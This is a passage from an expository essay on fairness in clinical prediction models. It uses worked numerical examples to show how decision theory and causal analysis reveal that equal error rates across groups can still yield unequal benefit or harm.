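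The legitimation claim is only partly right. Authority that rests on a passed test alone is unearned. But a hospital that has named the benefit, defended its justifier, checked its labels and listened to its patients has earned some authority, partly through the test. Whether hospitals in fact grant authority because of a passed test is a separate question. The clearest example of someone using a passed test as a defence comes from the courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, it had wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk 1.9 times as often as white defendants. Green recounts that the company behind COMPAS and several academics replied that the tool was fair because a high-risk label meant a similar probability of reoffending for both races.

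The medical literature so far contains two opposite predictions. Starke and colleagues fear that the common belief in the objectivity of algorithms will entrench discriminatory practice. McCradden and colleagues similarly feared that clinicians would come to see a "fair" model as objective. Paulus and Kent, however, expect that formal criteria will open decisions to scrutiny. Determining which prediction is right requires evidence from hospitals.

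## Decision theory: why equal error rates can mean unequal benefit

Even if every outcome label is correct, a model can have the same error rates in two groups and still help one group while harming the other. Error rates leave out how common the condition is in each group and how much good or harm each decision does. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, accounts for both.

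### From four outcomes to a threshold

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide who should get a drug. The drug helps ill patients but gives healthy ones only side effects. Each patient is either ill or healthy and either treated or untreated, so there are four possible outcomes. The letters a to d stand for the utilities of these outcomes, measured here as quality of life on an invented scale from 0 to 100.

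| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the drug | a = 60 (true positive) | b = 90 (false positive) |
| Does not get it | c = 20 (false negative) | d = 100 (true negative) |

If a patient's probability of being ill is p, the expected quality of life is pa + (1 − p)b with the drug and pc + (1 − p)d without it. The drug is the better choice when p(a − c) is larger than (1 − p)(d − b). The best decision threshold t is the risk at which the two are equal:

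t / (1 − t) = (d − b) / (a − c)

Here the right-hand side is 10/40, so t is 20 per cent. At that risk there are four healthy patients for every ill one. Together the four lose 40 points, 10 each, which is as much as the ill patient gains.

This calculation assumes that p is the patient's real risk. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that if a model misstates risk, the hospital has to move its cut-off. The right cut-off is the score at which 20 per cent of patients turn out to be ill. If 20 per cent of patients with a score of 30 per cent turn out to be ill, the hospital should treat patients who score 30 per cent or higher.

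### Net benefit

The average utility in a group of N patients is

U = (a·TP + b·FP + c·FN + d·TN) / N

where TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Let π be the prevalence, the share of the group that is ill. Every ill patient is either a true positive or a false negative, so FN = πN − TP, and likewise TN = (1 − π)N − FP. Substituting these and the equation for the threshold gives

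U = d − (d − c)π + (a − c) × (TP − FP × t/(1 − t)) / N

The first two terms, d − (d − c)π, are the average utility if nobody gets the drug. The rest is what the model adds. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed judging models by this added part alone, in units of a − c, the value of treating one ill patient. They called the result net benefit:

NB = (TP − FP × t/(1 − t)) / N

A net benefit of 0.05 means that using the model does as much good as treating five ill patients in every hundred people and no healthy ones. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) point out in *Decision curve analysis revisited* that net benefit cannot exceed the prevalence, which only a perfect model reaches, and that it is negative when the harm from needless treatment exceeds the good from treating ill patients.

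### The same error rates in two groups

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, with 20 per cent ill in group 1 and 5 per cent ill in group 2. The model flags 80 per cent of the ill patients and 20 per cent of the healthy ones in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. With a threshold of 20 per cent, each false positive cancels out a quarter of the benefit of a true positive.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
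|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 50 |
| True positives | 160 | 40 |
| False positives | 160 | 190 |
| Net benefit | (160 − 40) / 1,000 = 0.12 | (40 − 47.5) / 1,000 = −0.0075 |
| Average quality of life, nobody treated | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| Average quality of life, model in use | 88.8 | 95.7 |

Group 2 would be better off if the hospital switched the model off. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives net benefit as sensitivity × π − (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) × t/(1 − t). For this model, that comes to 0.85π − 0.05, so the model does net harm in any group where fewer than about 5.9 per cent of patients are ill, even if its error rates are the same across groups.

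A hospital could arrive at this result without thinking about fairness. Many researchers choose a cut-off by maximising the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index leaves out prevalence and the harm of side effects. It is 0.60 at true-positive and false-positive rates of 80 and 20 per cent, and only 0.45 at rates of 50 and 5 per cent, so a researcher using it would choose the first pair even though the second suits group 2 much better.

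To see why, suppose the model sorts patients into three levels. (The half-patients arise because the figures are averages.)

| Score | Group 1: patients | Ill | Risk | Group 2: patients | Ill | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 140 | 100 | 71% | 72.5 | 25 | 34% |
| Middle | 180 | 60 | 33% | 157.5 | 15 | 9.5% |
| Low | 680 | 40 | 6% | 770 | 10 | 1.3% |

The score separates the ill from the healthy equally well in both groups, so its ROC curve is the same in both. But a middle score means a 33 per cent risk in group 1 and a 9.5 per cent risk in group 2, because illness is less common in group 2. To reach a true positive rate of 80 per cent in both groups, the hospital has to treat middle scorers in both. In group 2, this reaches 15 more ill patients but adds 142.5 needless treatments, or 9.5 for each ill patient, when the utilities justify at most four.

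If the hospital treats only the high scorers in group 2, it moves that group along the ROC curve to a true positive rate of 50 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The net benefit becomes (25 − 47.5/4) / 1,000, or about 0.013. The model now helps both groups, but it fails equalised odds by a wide margin.

Rousson and Zumbrunn give the general rule. The best point on an ROC curve is where its slope equals

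[(1 − π) / π] × [t / (1 − t)]

This comes to 1 in group 1 and 4.75 in group 2. In the example, the curve has a slope of 10 over the high scorers, 2 over the middle scorers and 0.25 over the low scorers. The hospital should therefore select the high and middle scorers in group 1 but only the high scorers in group 2. Two groups with the same curve and the same threshold will generally need different error rates if the condition is more common in one of them.

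The hospital could instead restore equalised odds by treating only high scorers in both groups. Group 1's net benefit would then fall from 0.12 to 0.09, with 60 fewer ill patients treated, and group 2 would gain nothing.

### Prevalence and the impossibility theorems

The same numbers show why the fairness criteria conflict. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged patients who are ill. At equal error rates it is 160 out of 320 in group 1, or 50 per cent, but only 40 out of 230 in group 2, or 17 per cent. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that links these figures:

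FPR = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of ill patients whom the model misses. The identity follows from counting patients. There are πN × (1 − FNR) true positives. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of false positives, and dividing the result by the (1 − π)N healthy patients gives the FPR. The identity gives 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group 1 and 0.0526 × 4.75 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group 2.

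If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different prevalence, the identity implies that their false positive rates must differ. To match group 1's predictive value of 50 per cent while catching 80 per cent of the ill, group 2 would need a false positive rate of 4.2 per cent. The model cannot achieve this, because its false positive rate in group 2 is already 5 per cent when it catches only half of the ill. The main exception is a perfect model, which makes no errors in either group.

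Chouldechova used the result to explain the dispute over COMPAS. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about risk scores. Except in special cases, a calibrated model cannot give two groups both the same average score among ill patients and the same average score among healthy patients. In the three-level example, a calibrated model would give ill patients an average predicted risk of 47 per cent in group 1 and 20 per cent in group 2.

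*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reads these theorems as conflicts between criteria that were flawed to begin with, whereas many people have read them as a tragic choice between equally good ideals. The example partly supports the paper's reading. A hospital that wants the greatest benefit for each group faces no dilemma here, because it can treat everyone whose risk is at least 20 per cent, and both groups then do as well as the score allows.

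### One standard, different error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute the problem to what economists call infra-marginality. Whether decision-makers apply the same standard to everyone depends on how they treat people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold, but error rates depend on the whole distribution of risk. In the example, the hospital treats both groups from a 20 per cent risk upwards, and the error rates differ only because group 1 has more people far above that threshold.

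Error rates can also change when nobody's treatment changes. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine police arresting more low-risk Black people for minor drug offences. Courts release them all before trial, and the false positive rate for Black defendants falls because the number of harmless defendants has grown. Similarly, if a hospital started scoring another 950 healthy people from group 2 and they all received low scores, the false positive rate in group 2 would halve, although every earlier patient's care would stay the same.

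Corbett-Davies and Goel used data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, to show what enforcing parity could involve. If society were willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the best threshold would be a 25 per cent risk for everyone. Equal false positive rates would require a threshold of 17 per cent for one group and 31 per cent for the other, so courts would detain some people below 25 per cent and release others above it. Developers could also equalise the rates by discarding information. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants until the rates matched, the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. This counts against the hope that a gap in false positive rates will push developers to collect better data on the group with the higher rate.

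Calibration gives an assurance that parity does not, although Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah aimed the "veneer" critique at both. If a model is calibrated within a group and the hospital treats everyone at or above the right threshold, t, the patients at each treated score have an average risk of at least t, so the net benefit cannot be negative. At equal error rates, the predictive value in group 2 was 17 per cent, below the threshold of 20 per cent, which is a sign that the hospital was treating people whose real risk was too low.

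Calibration gives only modest assurance. Suppose the hospital ignored the score in group 2 and gave all 1,000 patients a predicted risk of 5 per cent. The model would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody in the group would get the drug, including the 25 ill high scorers who should have had it. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that developers should use all the information that improves the estimates, even group membership. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from diabetes screening. With a model that left out race and ethnicity, nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients would have missed a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 per cent of white patients would have been screened at an expected net loss.

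By the same reasoning, Pfohl and colleagues predicted in 2022 that training a model to satisfy equalised odds or demographic parity would typically lower utility. The constraint can shift the threshold away from the best one, distort the predicted risks so that the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, or make the model less accurate. They assumed that outcomes were recorded equally accurately for every group, that the hospital could treat everyone above the threshold, and that the data and the choice of problem reflected the values of the patients affected.

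### The burden a group starts with

Net benefit measures what a model adds, not how well off a group is. If nobody gets the drug, net benefit is zero in both groups, although 200 people in group 1 and 50 in group 2 are ill and untreated. The term that Vickers and Elkin dropped, (d − c)π, matters when comparing groups, but not when comparing two models for the same patients, because it is the same for both models.

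Jose Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore put it back, in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*. They set the difference between a healthy patient and an ill, untreated one to 1, which gives

sNB = 1 − π + λ·NB, with λ = (a − c) / (d − c)

Subgroup net benefit, sNB, is 1 if everyone in the group is free of the condition or fully cured, and 0 if everyone is ill and untreated. λ is the share of the loss from illness that treatment restores. In the example, it is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.5. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest using the relative risk reduction from studies of the treatment as an estimate of λ, such as the 0.58 reported for one diabetes prevention programme.

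| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 0.800 | 0.950 | 0.150 |
| Equalised odds at 80% and 20% | 0.860 | 0.946 | 0.086 |
| Equalised odds at 50% and 5% | 0.845 | 0.957 | 0.112 |
| Everyone with a risk of at least 20% | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.097 |

Under the last policy, group 1 gains about nine times as much from the model as group 2, but still has a much heavier burden. Better prediction cannot close the gap, because even a perfect model would raise group 1 only to 0.90, which is below group 2's level before anyone was treated. Raising group 1 further would require a better drug or fewer people in the group falling ill.

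The second policy has the smallest gap, but only because it lowers group 2's benefit. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues instead propose the maximin goal, which is to maximize the benefit of the worst-off group. The second and fourth policies tie by that standard, and the fourth is preferable because its total benefit is higher.

### When equalised odds does track benefit

Pfohl and a different group of colleagues had argued in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) that equalised odds amounts to equal benefit for some clinical tasks. They also use decision theory, assuming that a patient's utility starts at 1, that a missed illness lowers it by α₁ and that a needless treatment lowers it by α₀, with the same values for everyone. They then compare groups separately among ill patients and among healthy patients. The average utility is 1 − α₁ × FNR among the ill and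 1 − α₀ × FPR among the healthy, so it is equal across groups exactly when the error rates are.

The two-group example satisfies these conditions. With rates of 80 and 20 per cent, ill patients have an average quality of life of 52 in both groups, and healthy patients have 98 in both. The model still does net harm in group 2, because that group has 950 healthy members, who are harmed on average, and only 50 ill members, who benefit. A model can therefore benefit patients with the same outcome equally in both groups, yet help one group overall and harm the other. Chouldechova found the same structure in sentencing. If a high-risk label always adds the same number of years, the average gap in sentences between Black and white defendants with the same outcome is proportional to the gap in error rates.

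The choice of comparison is partly a moral question. An ill patient in group 2 could object that similar patients in group 1 have an 80 per cent chance of getting the drug, while theirs is only 50 per cent. The reply is that nobody knows in advance who is ill. Before diagnosis, each middle scorer in group 2 has a 9.5 per cent risk and would do better, on average, without the drug. For a non-polar decision, in Paulus and Kent's terms, this reply seems right, because raising the group's true positive rate would mean giving the drug to people who are expected to do worse with it. The reply is less persuasive when patients are competing for the drug.

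The 2019 paper called its assumptions an over-simplification. They left out patients' preferences, limited capacity, differences in how well treatment works, and biased outcome labels. Biased labels can invalidate every calculation in this section.

### Whose values set the threshold

All these results depend on four utilities that someone has to choose. Rousson and Zumbrunn describe the balance between the two kinds of error as subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. The claim that equalised odds harms group 2 holds only for people whose threshold is above 17.4 per cent, the group's predictive value. For someone with a threshold of 10 per cent, the model benefits group 2 even at equal error rates. Below a threshold of about 9.5 per cent, the rates of 80 and 20 per cent are the better choice for group 2. Analysts usually handle such disagreement with a decision curve,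 which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds.

Counting other people's interests can change who gets treatment. Suppose the hospital's managers count the drug's cost as a loss of 10 quality-of-life points for each patient who takes it. Then a falls to 50 and b to 80, and the threshold rises to 20/(20 + 30), or 40 per cent. Nobody in group 2 reaches that risk, so the whole group loses the drug even though the medical facts are unchanged. An audit of error rates would show a large disparity but not that a budget decision had caused it.

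Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), a team at Facebook, make a similar point about the company's own products in *Fairness On The Ground*. They recommend listing the harms and benefits for each subgroup, openly choosing whose to put first, and only then checking whether the system follows that choice. They assign the first two steps to people with authority over policy, advised by those affected, and the third to engineers. A hospital using decision theory must likewise make the value judgement itself, and must express it as a number.

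### Whether one threshold fits all patients

A single threshold is best for everyone only if the utilities are the same for everyone. If side effects lowered utility by 20 points instead of 10 for healthy patients in group 2, that group's threshold would be 33 per cent, which its high scorers only just exceed. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and add other exceptions: a decision-maker may want to avoid gambles, the estimates may be less certain for one group, and treating one person may affect others, as it does with an infectious disease. They still consider a single threshold the natural starting point. The formula for subgroup net benefit allows each group its own threshold and λ.

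A harder case arises when two groups have the same threshold but different stakes. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug that raises the quality of life of ill patients by 60 points in one group and 45 in the other, and harms healthy patients by 4 and 3 points respectively. The ratio of benefit to harm is 15 to 1 in both groups, so both have a threshold of 6.25 per cent. Half of each group is ill, and the model detects 90 per cent of the ill patients in the first group and 98 per cent in the second.

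When the groups are pooled, net benefit favors the model, but average quality of life favors treating everyone. Net benefit is 0.4693 for the model and 0.4667 for treating everyone, while average quality of life is 91.49 with the model and 91.50 if everyone gets the drug. The ranking flips because net benefit counts each treated patient as one unit, although a missed patient in the first group loses a third more than one in the second. The difference here is tiny, and a flip is possible only when the model is better than the alternative in one group and worse in the other. Subgroup net benefit has a similar problem if being ill and untreated is worse in one group than in another.

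Wang and colleagues also tried the test on SCORE2, a European model of cardiovascular risk, with a 3 per cent threshold chosen for illustration. Compared with giving everyone cholesterol-lowering treatment, using the model had a net benefit that was 0.0016 lower in men and 0.0035 higher in women. The pooled result favoured the model, which would have been misleading if treatment were more than 2.16 times as effective in men as in women. The ratio estimated in studies is about 1.87, so the conclusion held, but narrowly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was miscalibrated for men, in which case recalibrating it would remove the conflict.

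Statisticians have disagreed about how often to analyze subgroups. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg argued in 2017 that analysts should start with the whole population, because subgroups usually have little data and separate conclusions need compelling evidence. The 2026 paper, which Van Calster and Steyerberg also worked on, still accepts this as a reasonable start when subgroup estimates are imprecise, but treats opposite results in two groups as a warning.

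### Limited capacity

If the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold, helping one group takes nothing from another. Choosing the best policy for each group then gives both the highest total benefit and the best result for the worst-off group. In the example, these policies require about 392 courses of the drug.

Suppose only 212 courses are available. The high scorers in group 1 have the highest risk, so 140 courses go to them. The other 72 could go to the high scorers in group 2, whose risk is 34 per cent, or to middle scorers in group 1, whose risk is 33 per cent. Those 72 courses would do as much good as about 13 true positives if they went to group 2, and about 12 if they went to group 1.

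| Who gets the last 72 courses | Total benefit, in true positives | sNB of group 1 | sNB of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers in group 2 | 103 | 0.845 | 0.957 |
| Middle scorers in group 1 | 102 | 0.851 | 0.950 |

The first policy does the most good in total, and the second does the most for the worse-off group. The hospital can also split the 72 courses. If it plots total benefit on one axis and the sNB of the worst-off group on the other, these policies form a line that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call a Pareto front. From any point on this line, the hospital can improve one measure only by worsening the other. Policies off the line are wasteful. For example, a lottery among all 2,000 patients would do worse on both measures.

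The curve shows how much total benefit the hospital would lose by favouring the worst-off group, in this case about 1 per cent. The loss was also small in the lung cancer example that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues worked through with UK Biobank data. The first policy in the table happens to satisfy equalised odds, since it treats only high scorers in both groups. Here, meeting the criterion does not reduce total benefit, but a hospital that wanted to help the worse-off group would have to violate it.

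With only 140 courses of the drug, giving them all to high scorers in group 1 is best for both the total and the worst-off group, so the curve shrinks to a single point. But none of the 50 ill patients in group 2 gets the drug, though they are as ill as the patients in group 1 who do. Giving every high scorer the same chance would satisfy equalised odds but reach about 82 ill patients instead of 100. Some people would accept that loss for the sake of equal chances. Subgroup net benefit cannot settle whether they should, because it averages over groups and so gives no weight to being an ill member of a healthy group.

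*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, by Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, separates rationing from other decisions for this reason. Its expert panel advised that the most accurate model may bring the greatest total benefit without distributing it equitably. Since there is no agreed principle for choosing between total benefit and equitable distribution, the guidance recommends a fair process that involves the people affected, makes the rules public, and allows for revision and appeals. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues mention another option, spending more so that fewer patients have to compete.

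## Causal analysis: from the prediction to the patient's health

Decision theory can show that equal error rates bring unequal benefit, but it assumes that the outcome labels and the estimated treatment effects are correct. Checking these inputs means asking causal questions about how people fell ill, who diagnosed them and what the treatment did for them.

### Potential outcomes and causal diagrams

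Statisticians define a treatment's effect by comparing two potential outcomes for the same patient. Let T be 1 if a patient gets a drug and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient has a heart attack and 0 if not. Y¹ is the value Y would take with the drug, and Y⁰ is the value it would take without it. The drug prevents a heart attack in a patient with Y⁰ = 1 and Y¹ = 0, and does nothing for someone who would have a heart attack either way. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one patient, so the records show Y¹ only for people who took the drug and Y⁰ only for people who did not.

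A standard prediction model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the risk under whatever care similar patients received in the past. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs P(Y⁰ = 1 | X), the risk without the drug, and P(Y¹ = 1 | X), the risk with it.

Causal diagrams help to show when these quantities differ. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and two variables can be associated even if no arrow joins them. One reason is a confounder, a common cause of both. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give an example from PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure pills, it gives a five-year risk of 11 per cent. If the doctor enters that she takes no pills, the risk drops to 8 per cent. Stopping the pills would hardly protect her. More likely, past high blood pressure, which the model leaves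 out, led doctors to prescribe pills and also damaged patients' hearts:

pills ← past high blood pressure → heart disease

Another reason is a collider, a common effect of two variables. Suppose that people who rarely exercise are more likely to use a covid-19 app, and so are people who are infected:

little exercise → uses the app ← infection

Among app users, people who exercise a lot will then be more likely to have an infection, even if exercise has no effect on infection, because they needed some other reason to sign up. Any database that records only some people can create false associations in this way.

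A patient benefits from a prediction model through a longer chain:

need → recorded label → prediction → treatment → health

A group fairness test compares the prediction with the label. Problems that affect patients' health can arise outside that comparison if the label doesn't reflect patients' need for care, if the data omit some patients, if past treatment altered the recorded outcome, or if the treatment reaches or helps one group less than another.

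### When the label misses need

In the earlier example of underdiagnosis, group 2 had more illness than group 1. Suppose instead that two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 who are ill. Doctors have diagnosed all 200 in group 1 but only 100 in group 2. The model flags 80 per cent of the diagnosed patients and 20 per cent of everyone else.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed patients flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
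| Undiagnosed patients flagged | 160 of 800 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Ill patients flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 160 of 800 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

Measured against the diagnoses, equalised odds hold exactly, but the model misses 40 ill patients in group 1 and 100 in group 2. If doctors diagnose a share r of the ill patients, then

true sensitivity = r × (measured true positive rate) + (1 − r) × (measured false positive rate)

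For group 2 this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50 per cent. The formula assumes that the model cannot distinguish undiagnosed patients from healthy ones, which is plausible if the model relies on tests that doctors order only when they suspect the disease.

The test can also mislead in the opposite case, when the model's true error rates are equal. Suppose undiagnosed patients look like diagnosed ones, so the model flags 80 per cent of all ill patients in both groups. In group 2, the 80 undiagnosed ill patients it flags count as false positives along with 160 healthy ones, so the measured false positive rate is 240 out of 900, or 27 per cent, against 20 per cent in group 1. A developer could make the measured rates equal by removing 60 of those 240 flags. If the developer chose them at random, about 20 would belong to ill people, and group 2's true sensitivity would fall from 80 to 70 per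 cent.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared the effects of biased labels and under-representation of a group in experiments. Changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative damaged fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data, and particularly affected its true positive rate. Recruiting more patients from a neglected group would not correct the biased labels if doctors kept missing those patients' illness.

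Training a model to predict a better label can help. Doctors underdiagnose perinatal depression in Black and Hispanic patients, so *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* trained models to predict the results of a screening questionnaire instead of diagnoses. The models had lower false negative rates for racial and ethnic minorities than for non-Hispanic White patients. These rates were informative because the researchers had first asked how the disparity in diagnosis arose. The approach depends on clinics screening everyone.

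Biased labels also complicate Corbett-Davies and Goel's advice to use all information that improves the estimates. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which leaving out a variable is certain to improve predictions of the true outcome, even though including it improves predictions of the label. For example, if one clinic seldom tests for a disease, a model that uses clinic as a variable will rate that clinic's patients as low-risk because few of them have been diagnosed. The same can happen when spending is used as a proxy for medical need.

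### When the data omit patients

Selection bias arises when a patient's inclusion in the data depends on something that matters to the prediction. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) works out which kinds of selection are harmful for a model that has each patient's group as an input and gives the best possible estimate of risk in the selected data. If selection depends only on the patient's group or other recorded characteristics, the model's estimates remain right for the whole population. If it depends only on the outcome, the estimates are wrong, but equally so for all groups. If it depends on both outcome and group, the errors can differ between groups.

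One selection mechanism in their simulation keeps 80 per cent of people without the outcome in each group, but keeps half of those with the outcome in one group and a quarter in the other. If two groups each had 1,000 otherwise similar patients, 200 of them ill, this selection would leave 100 ill and 640 healthy people in group 1 and 50 ill and 640 healthy people in group 2. A model that fits these data perfectly would estimate a risk of 13.5 per cent in group 1 and 7.2 per cent in group 2, although the true risk is 20 per cent in both. With a decision threshold of 10 per cent, the hospital would treat everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2. An auditor using the same records would find the model calibrated within both groups.

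### When past treatment altered the outcome

A team that developed a model of death from pneumonia hoped that hospitals could use it to send low-risk patients home. As van Geloven and colleagues recount, the model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had often survived because doctors gave them intensive hospital care, so sending them home could have killed some of them. The model correctly estimated P(Y = 1 | X), the risk of death under the care patients received, but the decision depended on P(Y⁰ = 1 | X), the risk without that care. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of the problem because some people in its data started statins during the study and the developers did not account for this.

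Fairness tests also give distorted results if doctors treated one group more than another. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a school where every pupil who gets a tutor passes the exam, but only boys attend because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice. Suppose a model perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor. Judged by the recorded results, it will appear to have made false positive errors about the boys who passed because of tutoring, and so to be unfair to boys.

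Coston and colleagues therefore propose to define error rates by what would happen without the intervention. Their counterfactual version of equalised odds requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.

They prove that ordinary equalised odds implies this version only if several quantities happen to balance. There is no reason to expect that balance when decision-makers have treated one group more often, or when treatment works better in one group.

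Coston and colleagues then simulated two groups with the same untreated risk and a treatment that cut the risk by 90 per cent in both. In one group 71 per cent of people received the treatment, and in the other 40 per cent did. A model of untreated risk initially had the same counterfactual error rates in both groups. They applied a standard correction to equalise error rates against the recorded outcomes. This raised the counterfactual false negative rate, calculated from predicted risks instead of yes-or-no flags, from 0.50 in both groups to 0.58 in the often-treated group and 0.64 in the undertreated group. The result supports the claim that enforcing a fairness criterion can do harm, although the patients were simulated.

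Real data suggest that the underlying problem can be large. Coston and colleagues studied more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which families to investigate. If staff investigated about half of all calls, as they currently do, a standard model would have dismissed nearly half of the cases in which officials later removed the child from home. A model that predicted the risk without an investigation would have flagged 73 per cent of them. The standard model looked better when both were evaluated in the usual way, against recorded outcomes. Coston and colleagues did not test the fairness correction on these data, because error rates by race were already balanced.

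### When treatment does not reach or help everyone equally

Suppose now that the labels are right and the model flags 160 of 200 ill patients in each group for referral to a specialist. In group 1, 80 per cent of these patients complete the referral, but in group 2 only 40 per cent do, because the clinic is far away and opens only during working hours. Treatment prevents disability in half of the patients who get it.

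| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Complete the referral | 128 | 64 |
| Avoid disability | 64 | 32 |

Group 2 gets half the benefit, although true sensitivity is equal. If we add the missed diagnoses from the earlier example, the number flagged in group 2 falls to 100 and the number who avoid disability falls to 20. Even a perfect model would protect only 40 people in group 2 from disability, so better prediction cannot close the gap, but transport or evening appointments could.

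McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* that hospitals should evaluate a model together with the staff, procedures and follow-up care around it, which they call an "intervention ensemble". They discuss IDx-DR, a system that examines images of the eye for diabetic retinopathy and recommends either a specialist visit or a later scan. Its trial found no significant difference in performance by race, ethnicity or sex. But the trial only tested diagnosis. It didn't test whether patients saw a specialist sooner or whether their disease progressed more slowly. They conclude that only patients' outcomes can confirm that a "fair" algorithm leads to fair treatment.

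### Accurate predictions that do harm

Whether it is fair to act on a bad prognosis can depend on the reason for it. In *Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning*, Goodman, Goel and Cullen (2018) imagine a hospital that tries to spare patients useless cancer treatment by withholding it from those an algorithm predicts will die soon. Many of these patients come from minority groups. If their tumours are genetically resistant to the treatment, withholding it may be appropriate. If the prediction reflects earlier patients who died because doctors treated them badly, withholding it is unfair. If those patients died because they could not afford to travel to follow-up visits, the hospital could help with travel. The algorithm could be equally accurate in all three cases.

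van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that monitoring accuracy after a model goes into use may not reveal the harm. In their example, a hospital limits palliative radiotherapy to patients whom a model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital takes treatment away from the people it helps.

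In an invented example, half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40 per cent of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20 per cent without it. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 per cent survive either way. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.65. If the hospital follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, ten more patients in every hundred die within six months. The AUC rises to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the two kinds of patient has widened. The same could happen to a group that doctors had undertreated. An accurate model would predict worse outcomes for its members, and a hospital that responded by withholding care would make the predictions come true.

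A calibration check would detect the problem here, because the model predicted 40 per cent survival for patients of whom only 20 per cent now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in the simple setting they study, that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes. Successful treatment also disturbs calibration. If nurse calls prevented readmissions among women but did nothing for men, the model would become miscalibrated only for women. An auditor might then conclude that the model was failing women, even though it had helped them.

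Some fairness constraints can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied bank loans, where repayment raises a borrower's credit score and default lowers it. The average change in group j's score is

Δμⱼ = Σₓ πⱼ(x) τⱼ(x) Δ(x)

where πⱼ(x) is the share of the group with score x, τⱼ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score. Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default takes away 100. A loan then helps on average if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it will lend only when the chance is above 80 per cent. A parity rule that makes the bank lend to people between those two figures helps them. If the rule pushes lending far enough below two-thirds, the group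 ends up worse off than if the bank had lent it nothing.

Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each leave the disadvantaged group better off, unchanged or worse off. In some settings, only demographic parity makes the group worse off. They also find that the criteria do harm in fewer situations if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay. Similarly, parity in medicine should be more likely to help when a model underestimates a group's need and the treatment has few side effects. But Liu and colleagues also show that an institution with a good model of how decisions affect people can pursue the group's improvement directly. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) takes this approach by training models under constraints on delayed impact.

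### Equal performance in representative data

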